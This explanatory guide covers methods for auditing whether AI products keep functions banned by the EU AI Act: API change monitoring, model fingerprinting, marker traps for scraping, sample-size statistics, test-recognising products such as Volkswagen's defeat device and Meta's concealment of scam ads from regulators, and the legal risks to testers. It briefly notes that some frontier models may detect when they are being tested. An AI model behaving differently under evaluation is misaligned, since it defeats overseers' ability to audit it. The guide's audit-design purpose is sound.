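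All these local comparisons need the model's weights, so they would help detect a prohibited capability in a product built on a model with published weights, but not in one built on a closed model.

### Monitoring an API for changes

An investigator can watch for when a closed model changes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token before choosing one, and some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, asking for one token in reply. They compared the average probabilities, on a logarithmic scale, from one day to the next.

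The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, whose users might expect more stability. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so the cause of most of the changes is unknown.

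The main obstacle is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI providers, returned token probabilities. In a 2026 study, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues got around this by looking for prompts at which a model is almost evenly divided between two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can tip it towards one of them, which a tester can see from the text alone. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

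Monitoring an API for model changes is probably most useful for showing when an earlier test for a banned function is out of date. It cannot show whether the function has been removed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that when a provider replaces a model, earlier audit results no longer describe the model in use, and nothing in the results shows this. The model's name may also stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An investigator who found no banned function in March could monitor the API cheaply and repeat the full test whenever the monitoring detects a change.

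The alarm can also miss changes, because adding or removing a filter for one subject may not affect the reply to "x". The monitoring should therefore include some harmless prompts close to the banned function. Emotion recognition tools that score a face or voice are easier to monitor, since the tester can send the same recordings every week and compare the scores.

### Identifying the model by its fingerprint

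Fingerprinting tries to identify which model is answering. The tester sends a fixed set of questions that models tend to answer in distinctive ways, then compares the replies with a database of replies from known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this method on "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often more cheaply or in countries where the makers don't sell them. They checked 24 endpoints at three resellers, and 11 failed. The "GPT-5" offered by two of the resellers, for instance, most resembled GLM-4, a small Chinese open model.

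Investigators who test a company's model through such a reseller may therefore be testing another company's model. Asking the model its name doesn't help much. When Cai and colleagues gave several models a hidden instruction to call themselves Llama, most of them usually did.

A model with the right fingerprint may still behave differently from the original. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

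The studies measured detection in different ways and altered their models differently, so the results in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What the tester needs | Size of test | Detection in trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test (Gao and colleagues) | Text answers, and a published model or earlier answers | About 250 answers from each side | Median of 77% of compressed or watermarked models | Under $1 per test |
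| Surprise scores (*API-TAIL*) | Text answers and the model's weights | 200 answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of answers substituted | Under $0.16, plus a few minutes of computing |
| Token probabilities (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues) | An API that returns probabilities | 10 one-token answers from each side | Ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 92% of the time | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
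| Evenly divided prompts (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues) | Text answers | 5 prompts, 3 new answers each | Ranked them correctly about 90% of the time | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Fingerprinting (Zhang and colleagues) | Text answers and a database of known models | 100 queries per endpoint | 95% of substituted models, with 3% false alarms | Not reported |

The yearly costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. At these prices, a newsroom could monitor dozens of products. But all five methods analyse text, so they would need adapting to show whether an image generator had changed after the EU's ban on intimate material.

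### ChatGPT's silent switch in September 2025

Users can notice a model switch without statistics. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen one model found that another was answering some of their messages. The pseudonymous lex-au reports in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that an investigation published on X on 27 September used telemetry, data that software sends about its own operation, to show that ChatGPT was passing conversations to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

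The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing a "safety routing system". He said ChatGPT might temporarily switch to a different model when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that the switching happened message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had described such a system on 2 September, but only for users in acute distress.

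Subscribers complained that they could not turn off the model switching or easily tell when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence.

OpenAI was adding a safeguard, but a company could use the same technique to keep a banned function by sending most messages to a cleaned-up model and a few to the old one. A tester who sent only neutral prompts would never see the old model. The episode also shows why testers should save the technical data that comes with each answer, which can reveal a switch between models that is hard to see in the text.

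### Is the product still taking forbidden data?

Some prohibitions concern what a product collects, not what it produces. Outsiders rarely see this collection directly because it happens on the company's own servers. They can instead plant a marker, which is information the product could have obtained only by a forbidden route. The tester publishes an invented fact on a new web page, closes every permitted route to the page, and asks the product a question it could answer only from that page.

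The question must not contain the answer, and the tester should ask it before publishing the page to check that the product can't guess the answer. A second page, open to everyone and containing a different invented fact, serves as a positive control.

Cloudflare, which sells website owners tools for blocking crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically), used this method in 2025 on the AI search engine Perplexity. Cloudflare set up several test domains, each with a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may visit on a site. These files prohibited all automated access. Cloudflare also blocked the crawlers that Perplexity publicly declares as its own, then asked Perplexity about the sites.

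Cloudflare reports that when Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, Perplexity used another one that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised crawler as well, Perplexity gave only vague answers, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of secretly crawling sites despite explicit blocks*. This is the most convincing part of the test, because the drop in answer quality after the second block links the disguised crawler to the earlier answers. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped.

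Cloudflare has a commercial interest in making crawlers look like a threat, but anyone with a spare domain can repeat most of the test. The result doesn't show whether Perplexity ran the disguised crawler itself or used a supplier. A robots.txt file is a site owner's instruction, not a law, so the test also doesn't settle whether Perplexity was allowed to ignore it.

Reddit described a similar trap in its October 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity and three data-collection companies. It created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was "not otherwise accessible anywhere on the internet". Within hours, Perplexity's search results contained the post's content, according to Daring Fireball's account of the lawsuit, *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025). In its complaint, Reddit (2025) compared the post to marked banknotes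 in a bank robbery.

The design suits Reddit's accusation that the data-collection companies copied its content from Google's results pages without visiting Reddit. Reddit's own server records would not have shown such copying, but the marker could. If Reddit closed every other route, the test is strong evidence that the content came through Google. It is weaker evidence of who took the content from Google and of whether Perplexity knew how its suppliers worked. The description of the test also comes from a party to the lawsuit.

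Perplexity's spokesperson, Beejoli Shah, said the company would "always fight vigorously for users' rights to freely and fairly access public knowledge" and called its approach "principled and responsible", according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. In a longer reply posted on Reddit, Perplexity argued that it only did what human users do when they share content and links. It guessed that the lawsuit was a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI over training data, and said it "doesn't train foundation models", according to Banner Witcoff's *Reddit Sues Perplexity Alleging Illegal Scraping of Google Excerpts* (2025).

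These replies defend the use of public content but do not address how the test post reached Perplexity. The statement about training is compatible with Reddit's result, since a search product can retrieve and repeat a page without training a model on it. A marker that appears in an answer within hours is therefore evidence of retrieval, not of training.

Markers could also help enforce another of the AI Act's original bans, which covers building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. A tester could put a new AI-generated face on an unlinked web page and later search for that face in a commercial face recognition service. If the service returned the page, it must have collected the image after the tester published it. The tester would need many such pages on different sites to show that the collection was untargeted. If the service returned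 none of them, it might have stopped scraping, or its crawler might not have reached those pages yet.

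## What a failed search proves: the number of tests and products that recognise a test

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a capability is gone if the search would probably have found it. Suppose a face recognition company is still scraping the web, and its crawler picks up 5% of new pages. If a tester plants invented faces on ten pages, the crawler will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and the tester will find none of the faces in the company's service. If the tester plants 59 pages, the crawler will miss them all only about 5% of the time.

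### How many tests a search needs

Let p be the chance that a single test finds the function, if the product has it. The test then misses with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that number has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

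n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Chance that one test finds the function | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Investigators rarely know p in advance, but they can work backwards from a failed search to an upper limit for it. If n tests find nothing, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might wrongly conclude that their patients faced no risk. They recommended using it for more than 30 cases, since it overstates the limit in small samples.

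After 300 failed requests, the upper limit on the rate at which the product grants such requests is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 300 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. Even a 1% rate can matter a great deal for a popular product, because an image generator that received a million requests for banned material would grant 10,000 of them.

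Very small samples rule out almost nothing. The single refusal that Euronews got from Grok in January 2026 is compatible with Grok complying with up to 95% of such requests.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If a model always chooses its most likely answer, sending it the same request 300 times is little better than sending it once. Changing the wording, the photo or the recording helps, but if a filter blocks every request on the subject, all the tests will still fail to reveal the capability.

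### Why accounts can matter more than requests

Gating violates the independence assumption more seriously. Suppose 5% of a product's accounts have the function, and a request on those accounts succeeds half the time. Five requests from such an account find the function with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. For an account chosen at random, the chance is 5% of that, or about 4.8%. At 4.8%, the formula gives 61 accounts, or 305 requests at five requests each.

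If a tester sent all 305 requests from one account, the chance of finding the function would be only about 5%. The first few requests will almost certainly reveal the function if the account has it, so the rest would add almost nothing to that chance.

| Requests per account | Accounts for a 95% chance | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 119 |
| 2 | 79 | 158 |
| 5 | 61 | 305 |
| 10 | 59 | 590 |

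The best number of requests per account depends on how hard accounts are to create. If each one needs its own phone and payment card, five requests per account is sensible, and raising that to ten saves only two more accounts. If accounts are free and easy to create, sending one request from each of 119 accounts takes the fewest requests to find the function.

Vets have the same problem when they look for a disease that infects some herds but not others. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculated how to search a control zone for a virus that infects cattle. If 5% of herds had the disease and 30% of the animals in those herds carried it, vets would need to sample nine animals from each of 62 herds. If 30% of herds had it, nine herds would be enough.

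The Irish calculation assumes that vets choose the herds and animals at random. Sock-puppet accounts are not a random sample of a company's customers, so 61 of them may not give testers a 95% chance of finding a prohibited function. If the company offers the function only in Germany, testers with 61 accounts in Ireland will never find it, while testers with one account in each of the EU's 27 countries probably will. Testers should therefore use the formula to decide how many accounts to create for each trait that the company might use to decide who gets the function.

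### How far a result should change an investigator's mind

How much a failed search proves depends on more than the number of tests, because investigators usually know something about the company before they begin. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when a search finds nothing, statisticians should combine that result with what they already knew instead of relying on the rule of three alone. They can do this with Bayes' rule, which calculates how a new result should change an earlier belief.

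Suppose an investigator has read a vendor's old manuals and thinks there is a 30% chance that its product still has a banned function. If the function is there, the planned search will find it 60% of the time. The search also raises a false alarm for 2% of products without the function, perhaps because a tester mistakes a count of interruptions for an anger score. The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 such products.

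| | Search finds the function | Search finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function kept | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Function gone | 14 | 686 | 700 |
| Total | 194 | 806 | 1,000 |

Of the 806 products with a negative result, 120 still have the function, so a negative result lowers the investigator's estimate of the probability that a product has it from 30% to about 15%. Of the 194 products with a positive result, 180 have the function, so a positive result raises the estimate to about 93%.

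The conclusion depends on the investigator's starting belief that the product has the function, and investigators can reasonably disagree about it. If that belief is 70%, because the vendor advertised the function last month, a negative result lowers it to 49%. If it is 5%, because the investigator picked the product at random from a list of office software, a positive result raises it to 61%, so the investigator should repeat the test before publishing. If each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a survey of twenty products that all lack the function has about a one-in-three chance of wrongly accusing at least one vendor.

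A second negative result lowers the belief from 15% to about 7%, but only if the second search could have succeeded where the first failed. Trying a different method, such as finding an employee who uses the software, is therefore usually better than repeating the same free trials.

### Where the 60% comes from

The detection rate in this example should come from positive controls, which are products known to have the function. If testers run their whole search on such products 20 times and find the function 12 times, their best estimate is 60%. But 20 runs is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. After a negative result, the investigator would then put the probability that the product has the function between 22% and 8%. Reporting only the 15% that follows from the best estimate would make the search look more precise than it was.

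Testers would need to check the 2% false-alarm rate on products known not to have the function. By the rule of three, they would need about 150 runs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 2%. Most newsrooms can't do that, so it is more practical to have a second person repeat every positive result.

A control also has to be about as hard as the real search. Laboratory results can be too optimistic. According to *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, a blood test for this cattle disease detected 83% of infected animals in experiments but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia gave 75–80%. Similarly, a tool openly sold for scoring anger is an easy control, and finding that function is little evidence that the search would find one that a vendor has renamed or hidden behind an administrator's setting.

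These figures don't hold if the product treats testers differently from customers. Suppose a vendor's software recognises nine out of ten tests and switches the function off for them. The detection rate falls from 60% to 6%, and a negative result lowers the investigator's belief only from 30% to 29%. The positive controls would not reveal the problem, because they measure how well the search works on products that aren't hiding anything. Sending more requests wouldn't help much either, since a product that has recognised an account can refuse every request from it.

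### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-known product that recognised its tests was a car. To sell a model in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the model stays within pollution limits in standard laboratory tests. The car runs on rollers, speeding up and slowing down at prescribed rates. The main test of urban driving takes 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. Because the procedure is fixed, results are comparable between cars, but manufacturers also know exactly how the test will go.

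Engineers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment and measured their emissions on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

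| Car | In the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 g/km, within the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 g/km, within the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The engineers could rule out some ordinary explanations. They had checked all three cars for faults and found none. The road tests started with a warm engine, so the extra pollution a cold engine normally produces could not explain the excess. Vehicle C's results also made it unlikely that the portable equipment read too high, or that no diesel car could meet the limit in traffic.

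The choice of road mattered too. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, Vehicle B's emissions averaged about six times the limit. But they stayed below the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control set to about 120 km/h. If the engineers had tested the car only there, they would have concluded that it was clean.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating or name the manufacturers, and they wrote that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested. The university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that the two worst performers were Volkswagens. The road tests had shown that the laboratory results did not represent normal driving, but they had not shown why.

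In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the case covered about 590,000 cars sold in the United States. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

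The software had fooled the EPA for seven years, as Daly and Krisher (2015) reported for the Associated Press. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, explains why. The EPA had relied entirely on the standard tests, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the law required, and diesel cars were too small a part of the market to attract much attention. Roadside sensors in Colorado had also recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the university's study, but nobody noticed until they went back to the data.

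### Testing in ordinary use

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers in a letter that it might test any vehicle under conditions that could "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use" (Bunker 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). It began to vary the standard tests, add new ones and measure emissions on the road. The Inspector General found that this "special testing" exposed violations by other manufacturers. In January 2017, for instance, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using illegal software in Jeep and Ram diesels. The Inspector General recommended that the EPA tell manufacturers roughly what to expect from special testing, without revealing its methods.

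Investigators of AI products can copy much of this. They can vary the account, country, time of day and wording so that no single pattern identifies them. They can also use the product as customers do, through accounts with a normal history or with the help of a volunteer panel. But their task is harder than the engineers' in one respect, because a car's software stays in the car unless somebody updates it, whereas an AI company can run different software on its servers for each customer and change it overnight.

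The most direct way to find out whether a company treats testers differently is to compare announced with unannounced tests. Suppose researchers create 120 matching accounts, tell the company that 60 of them, chosen at random, belong to a study, and make the same request from all 120 in the same week. Nine unannounced accounts get the function and no announced account does. If the company treated both groups equally, all nine successes would fall in the unannounced group only about once in 700 studies.

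Such a gap would show that announced tests can't be trusted for this product, but it would not prove an intention to deceive, because the company may give all registered researchers a more restricted version. Similarly, the Inspector General says that illegal devices that weaken cars' pollution controls sometimes result from poor design. If neither group gets the function, the researchers still can't be sure the product lacks it, because the company may have recognised the unannounced accounts as well. Some frontier models may also detect signs that they are being tested.

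A company doesn't need to recognise individual testers if it knows what they will look for. In 2024 Japanese regulators were checking for scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of adverts. Internal documents seen by Reuters (republished in Carrier Management, 2025) show that Meta identified the most common search terms and celebrity names, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts it found. According to one memo, Meta found fewer than 100 such adverts in the last week of the effort and none in the last four days. The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

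Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said this wasn't misleading, because the company had removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about those adverts, but once Meta was cleaning up the results of particular searches, those searches no longer showed how common scams were in the rest of its advertising. Regulators could have checked by comparing the results for their usual search terms with the results for terms they had never used.

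Research on algorithm audits supports the same general conclusion. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) both find that a company can manipulate an audit if it can tell which requests come from the auditor.

### What to report after a failed search

When a report says "We found no evidence of the function", readers need enough detail to repeat the search and to tell whether it took one afternoon with a free account or a year's work in 27 countries. One useful practice comes from animal health authorities, who choose a "design prevalence" before they search for a disease. This is the level of infection that the search should be able to detect. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, a European study of the sheep and goat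 disease atypical scrapie, explains what this means for a negative result. If a search has a 95% chance of finding a disease that infects 10% of animals and finds no cases, up to 10% of the animals could still be infected.

A report on an AI product can likewise state how widely available a function could be without the search finding it. The table shows what a complete report might contain, using an invented search for emotion recognition in call-centre software.

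| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What the testers tried | Five recordings of an angry employee, played once on each account |
| Surfaces | Web dashboard only; no tests of the API or the phone app |
| From where, and as whom | 61 trial accounts posing as employers in Ireland and Germany |
| When | 1–19 March 2027, software version 8.2 |
| How often, and with what result | 305 attempts: 305 complete analyses with no emotion score, no errors |
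| Positive control | The same recordings produced an anger score in half of 40 attempts on a product that openly sells the function |
| What the search would probably have found | A function available on 5% or more of such trial accounts (95% chance) |
| What it could easily have missed | A function available on 1% of such accounts (45% chance of finding it) |
| What it could not have found | A function supplied only under negotiated contracts, in other countries, or on other surfaces |

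Testers should count only the attempts that worked as tests. If 100 of the 305 recordings had failed to upload, they would have to recalculate the chances using the other 205. They should also list the surfaces they did not test, since a product can behave differently from one surface to the next, as Grok did.

The dates matter because a company can change a product during the search. Godinot and colleagues mention that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. If the call-centre vendor had released version 8.3 on 10 March, the testers would have to report two smaller searches, one for each version. Each would have covered about 30 accounts and had roughly a 77% chance of finding a function available on 5% of accounts.

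## Legal limits for researchers and journalists

A thorough report on a search lists every account the testers created and every request they sent, so the company may learn from it that they broke its terms of service many times. Breaking a website's terms is rarely a crime, but the company can sue the testers or close their accounts. The table is only a rough guide, because the risks depend on the country and on what the testers did.

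| Method | Possible crime | Possible lawsuit | Loss of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published documents | Very unlikely | Defamation, if the conclusions are wrong | No |
| Unpacking an app | Unlikely | Copyright, breach of contract | Possible |
| Mystery shopping | Secret recording, in some places | Breach of a confidentiality agreement | Possible |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Unlikely in the US, less clear elsewhere | Breach of contract | Likely |
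| Volunteer panels | Unlikely | Privacy and data protection claims | Likely for the researchers |
| Probing an API | Unlikely with the tester's own account, more likely with a borrowed login | Breach of contract, copyright | Likely |
| Requesting illegal images | Serious risk | Claims by the people shown | Likely |

### Documents and app code

Anyone may read a public manual, and quoting it in a report is usually lawful. Unpacking an app carries more risk. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encrypted software, even if they copy nothing afterwards.

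The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years from the US ban on bypassing access controls on copyrighted works. One covers good-faith research on software security, but searching for a prohibited capability may not count as security research. Researchers asked for another exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, and the Librarian refused it in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts and terms of service, which an exemption would not change. The next exemptions are due in 2027.

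This reasoning suggests that typing an ordinary request into a chatbot doesn't break a lock, but getting past a filter against automated visitors might. In its lawsuit against Perplexity and its suppliers, Reddit relies on section 1201 and treats Google's defences against automated searches as a lock of this kind. Damages can range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted 1,000 automated requests separately, damages would start at $200,000.

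EU law gives people who have a lawful copy of a program the right to observe, study and test how it works while they use it, and a contract can't remove that right. They may decompile the program (turn it back into readable code) only for narrower purposes, such as making other software work with it or correcting errors. Looking for a hidden emotion-recognition feature doesn't clearly fit either purpose, so investigators in the EU take less legal risk by studying what the program does than by decompiling it.

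### Posing as a customer

American courts have been fairly tolerant of testers who pose as customers. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected a trespass claim against the broadcaster ABC, which had sent testers with hidden cameras into eye clinics posing as patients. The clinics were open to anyone who wanted an examination, and the testers had not disrupted them. The court compared the testers to restaurant critics who hide their identity and to people who pose as tenants to detect housing discrimination.

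Taking a job under false pretences is riskier. Two ABC reporters used false CVs to get work at Food Lion, an American supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled meat. A jury awarded Food Lion about $5.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $315,000. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), an appeals court threw out the fraud verdict and those damages. It upheld the findings that the reporters had trespassed and been disloyal to their employer, along with the $2 in damages awarded for them. The court also refused to compensate Food Lion for damage to its reputation from the broadcast, because it had not sued for defamation.

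An investigator who took a job at a call centre to see its staff dashboard would face similar claims. An existing employee has not lied to get access, but may have promised to keep the employer's information confidential. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It protects workers who report to their employer or an authority, but those who go straight to a journalist are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

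Recording a sales call can be a crime even if the tester's contact with the vendor is otherwise lawful. Most American states let a participant record a conversation without the others' consent, but California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. German criminal law also forbids secretly recording private conversations, so a tester who calls a vendor in Berlin should take written notes instead.

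Business software often comes with a confidentiality agreement, and some vendors' terms forbid customers from publishing test results. Testers should read both before accepting them. If an agreement would prevent publication, a public trial account may be more useful than a private demonstration, even if it shows less of the product.

### False accounts and automated requests in the United States

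The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access". For years, researchers feared that the law covered anyone who broke a website's terms, for instance by registering under a false name.

Two rulings have made it much less likely that testers who break a product's terms of service would violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers on recruitment websites to test for discrimination. A federal court in Washington decided that breaking the sites' terms would not violate the Act. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) also helps testers, although the Court did not rule on terms of service. A police officer had taken money to search a database that he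 was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see.

A tester who pays for API access and asks for a function that the terms forbid is therefore probably not committing a federal crime. But the Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password. *Sandvig* also doesn't bind other courts. In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, but companies can still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

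The risk rises when a company has told the investigator to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had let another company, Power Ventures, access their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block its connections, but Power Ventures continued. An appeals court held that after the letter it lacked authorisation, despite the users' permission. The case is older than *Van Buren*, but a volunteer panel that logs in to people's accounts should take such a letter seriously.

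Contract claims are easier for companies to bring. In the best-known example, hiQ Labs collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 an appeals court found that this probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but later that year a trial court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data automatically and by using contractors who created false accounts. The companies settled with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Testers who never log in may be safer. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court found that Meta's terms did not forbid a company to collect public data while logged out.

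### X's lawsuits against its critics

X brought several of these claims against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds. The centre had scraped posts from X for a report on hate speech. X sued in July 2023, accusing the centre of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, as Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X also alleged that the centre had used another organisation's login to get data about X from an analytics service.

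A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, saying it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted the centre to pay for advertising that X lost after the reports appeared, not for any damage scraping had done to its systems. The court would not let X use contract law to recover losses caused by criticism when it had not sued for defamation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* says the institute and other civil liberties groups had argued for this result in a brief to the court.

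The ruling helps people who publish critical research, but scraping still violates X's terms. A company might have a stronger case if it could show the cost of the extra server traffic, or if it only asked a court to stop the scraping. The claim about the login failed because X had not shown the kind of technical harm the law requires, so the decision does not establish that using a borrowed password is legal. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and investigators should check the appeal's status before relying on the dismissal.

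Researchers and journalists who win in court at home may still face a lawsuit abroad. X is also suing Media Matters, an American group that monitors conservative media, in Ireland over an article that X considers defamatory. A California judge had ordered X to stop the Irish case. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for the dispute to be heard in California, according to Varona (2025), *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*.

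For a small organisation, defending a case in another country can be a serious burden even if it wins. Cautious wording backed by saved evidence helps. For example, "this account received an anger score on 3 March" is easier to defend than a claim that the vendor "secretly spies on workers".

### Losing the accounts

A company can stop an investigation without a strong legal case. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose volunteers used a browser extension to share the political adverts they saw. Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy and cited its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

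The AI image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he tested whether its generator reproduced scenes from films. A ban can end a study of how a product changes over time, because a new account lacks the old one's history. Testers can save every output as they go and keep personal accounts out of the study, so that they don't also lose access to their personal email if they are banned. Opening new accounts after a ban may restore access, but it weakens any later claim that the testers thought they were allowed to use the service.

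### Data access in the EU

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data. These are services the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data and study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. They can work for a non-profit organisation instead of a university, but the article does not give journalists a right of access simply for being journalists.

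On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaking this rule. The Commission found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from independently collecting public data, including by scraping, and that X unnecessarily obstructed those who applied for access. The fine also covered X's blue ticks and its advertising archive. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

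The right under Article 40(12) would have helped researchers count the images that Grok posted publicly on X. It would not have let them open false accounts, see private chats or demand access to Grok's separate app. A vendor of call-centre software has no duty to give researchers such access. Article 40(12) is therefore useful for finding a prohibited capability on a large social network, but is little help with most of the products that the AI Act bans.

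### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, with no public-interest defence. An investigator who uses an ordinary account in an ordinary way has a good argument that the access was authorised. The argument is weaker for someone who opens an unprotected administrator page to check whether the product still has an emotion-recognition feature.

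Security researchers have campaigned for a legal defence for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one for people who find and report security weaknesses, provided they meet certain conditions. This defence might not cover a search for a banned function, because the function may be working as its maker intended and so might not count as a security weakness.

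### Tests that involve real people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to investigators as well as to the companies they study. A newsroom that uploads a volunteer's face or voice to a product is processing personal data and needs a legal basis, such as consent. Data about a person's sex life or health need extra protection, as do biometric data used to identify someone.

Each EU country must reconcile these rules with press freedom, and most exempt journalists from some of them. Academic researchers get narrower exceptions and usually need approval from an ethics committee. Because the details differ between countries, a project may need a separate legal check for each country where it has volunteers.

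A volunteer can withdraw consent, but the testers can't make an anonymous website delete their photo. The testers should explain this before the test, remove location data from the file, and avoid using a picture that already appears on the volunteer's public profiles. For emotion recognition, actors can record the test sentences, so the testers don't have to send recordings of real employees outside the office.

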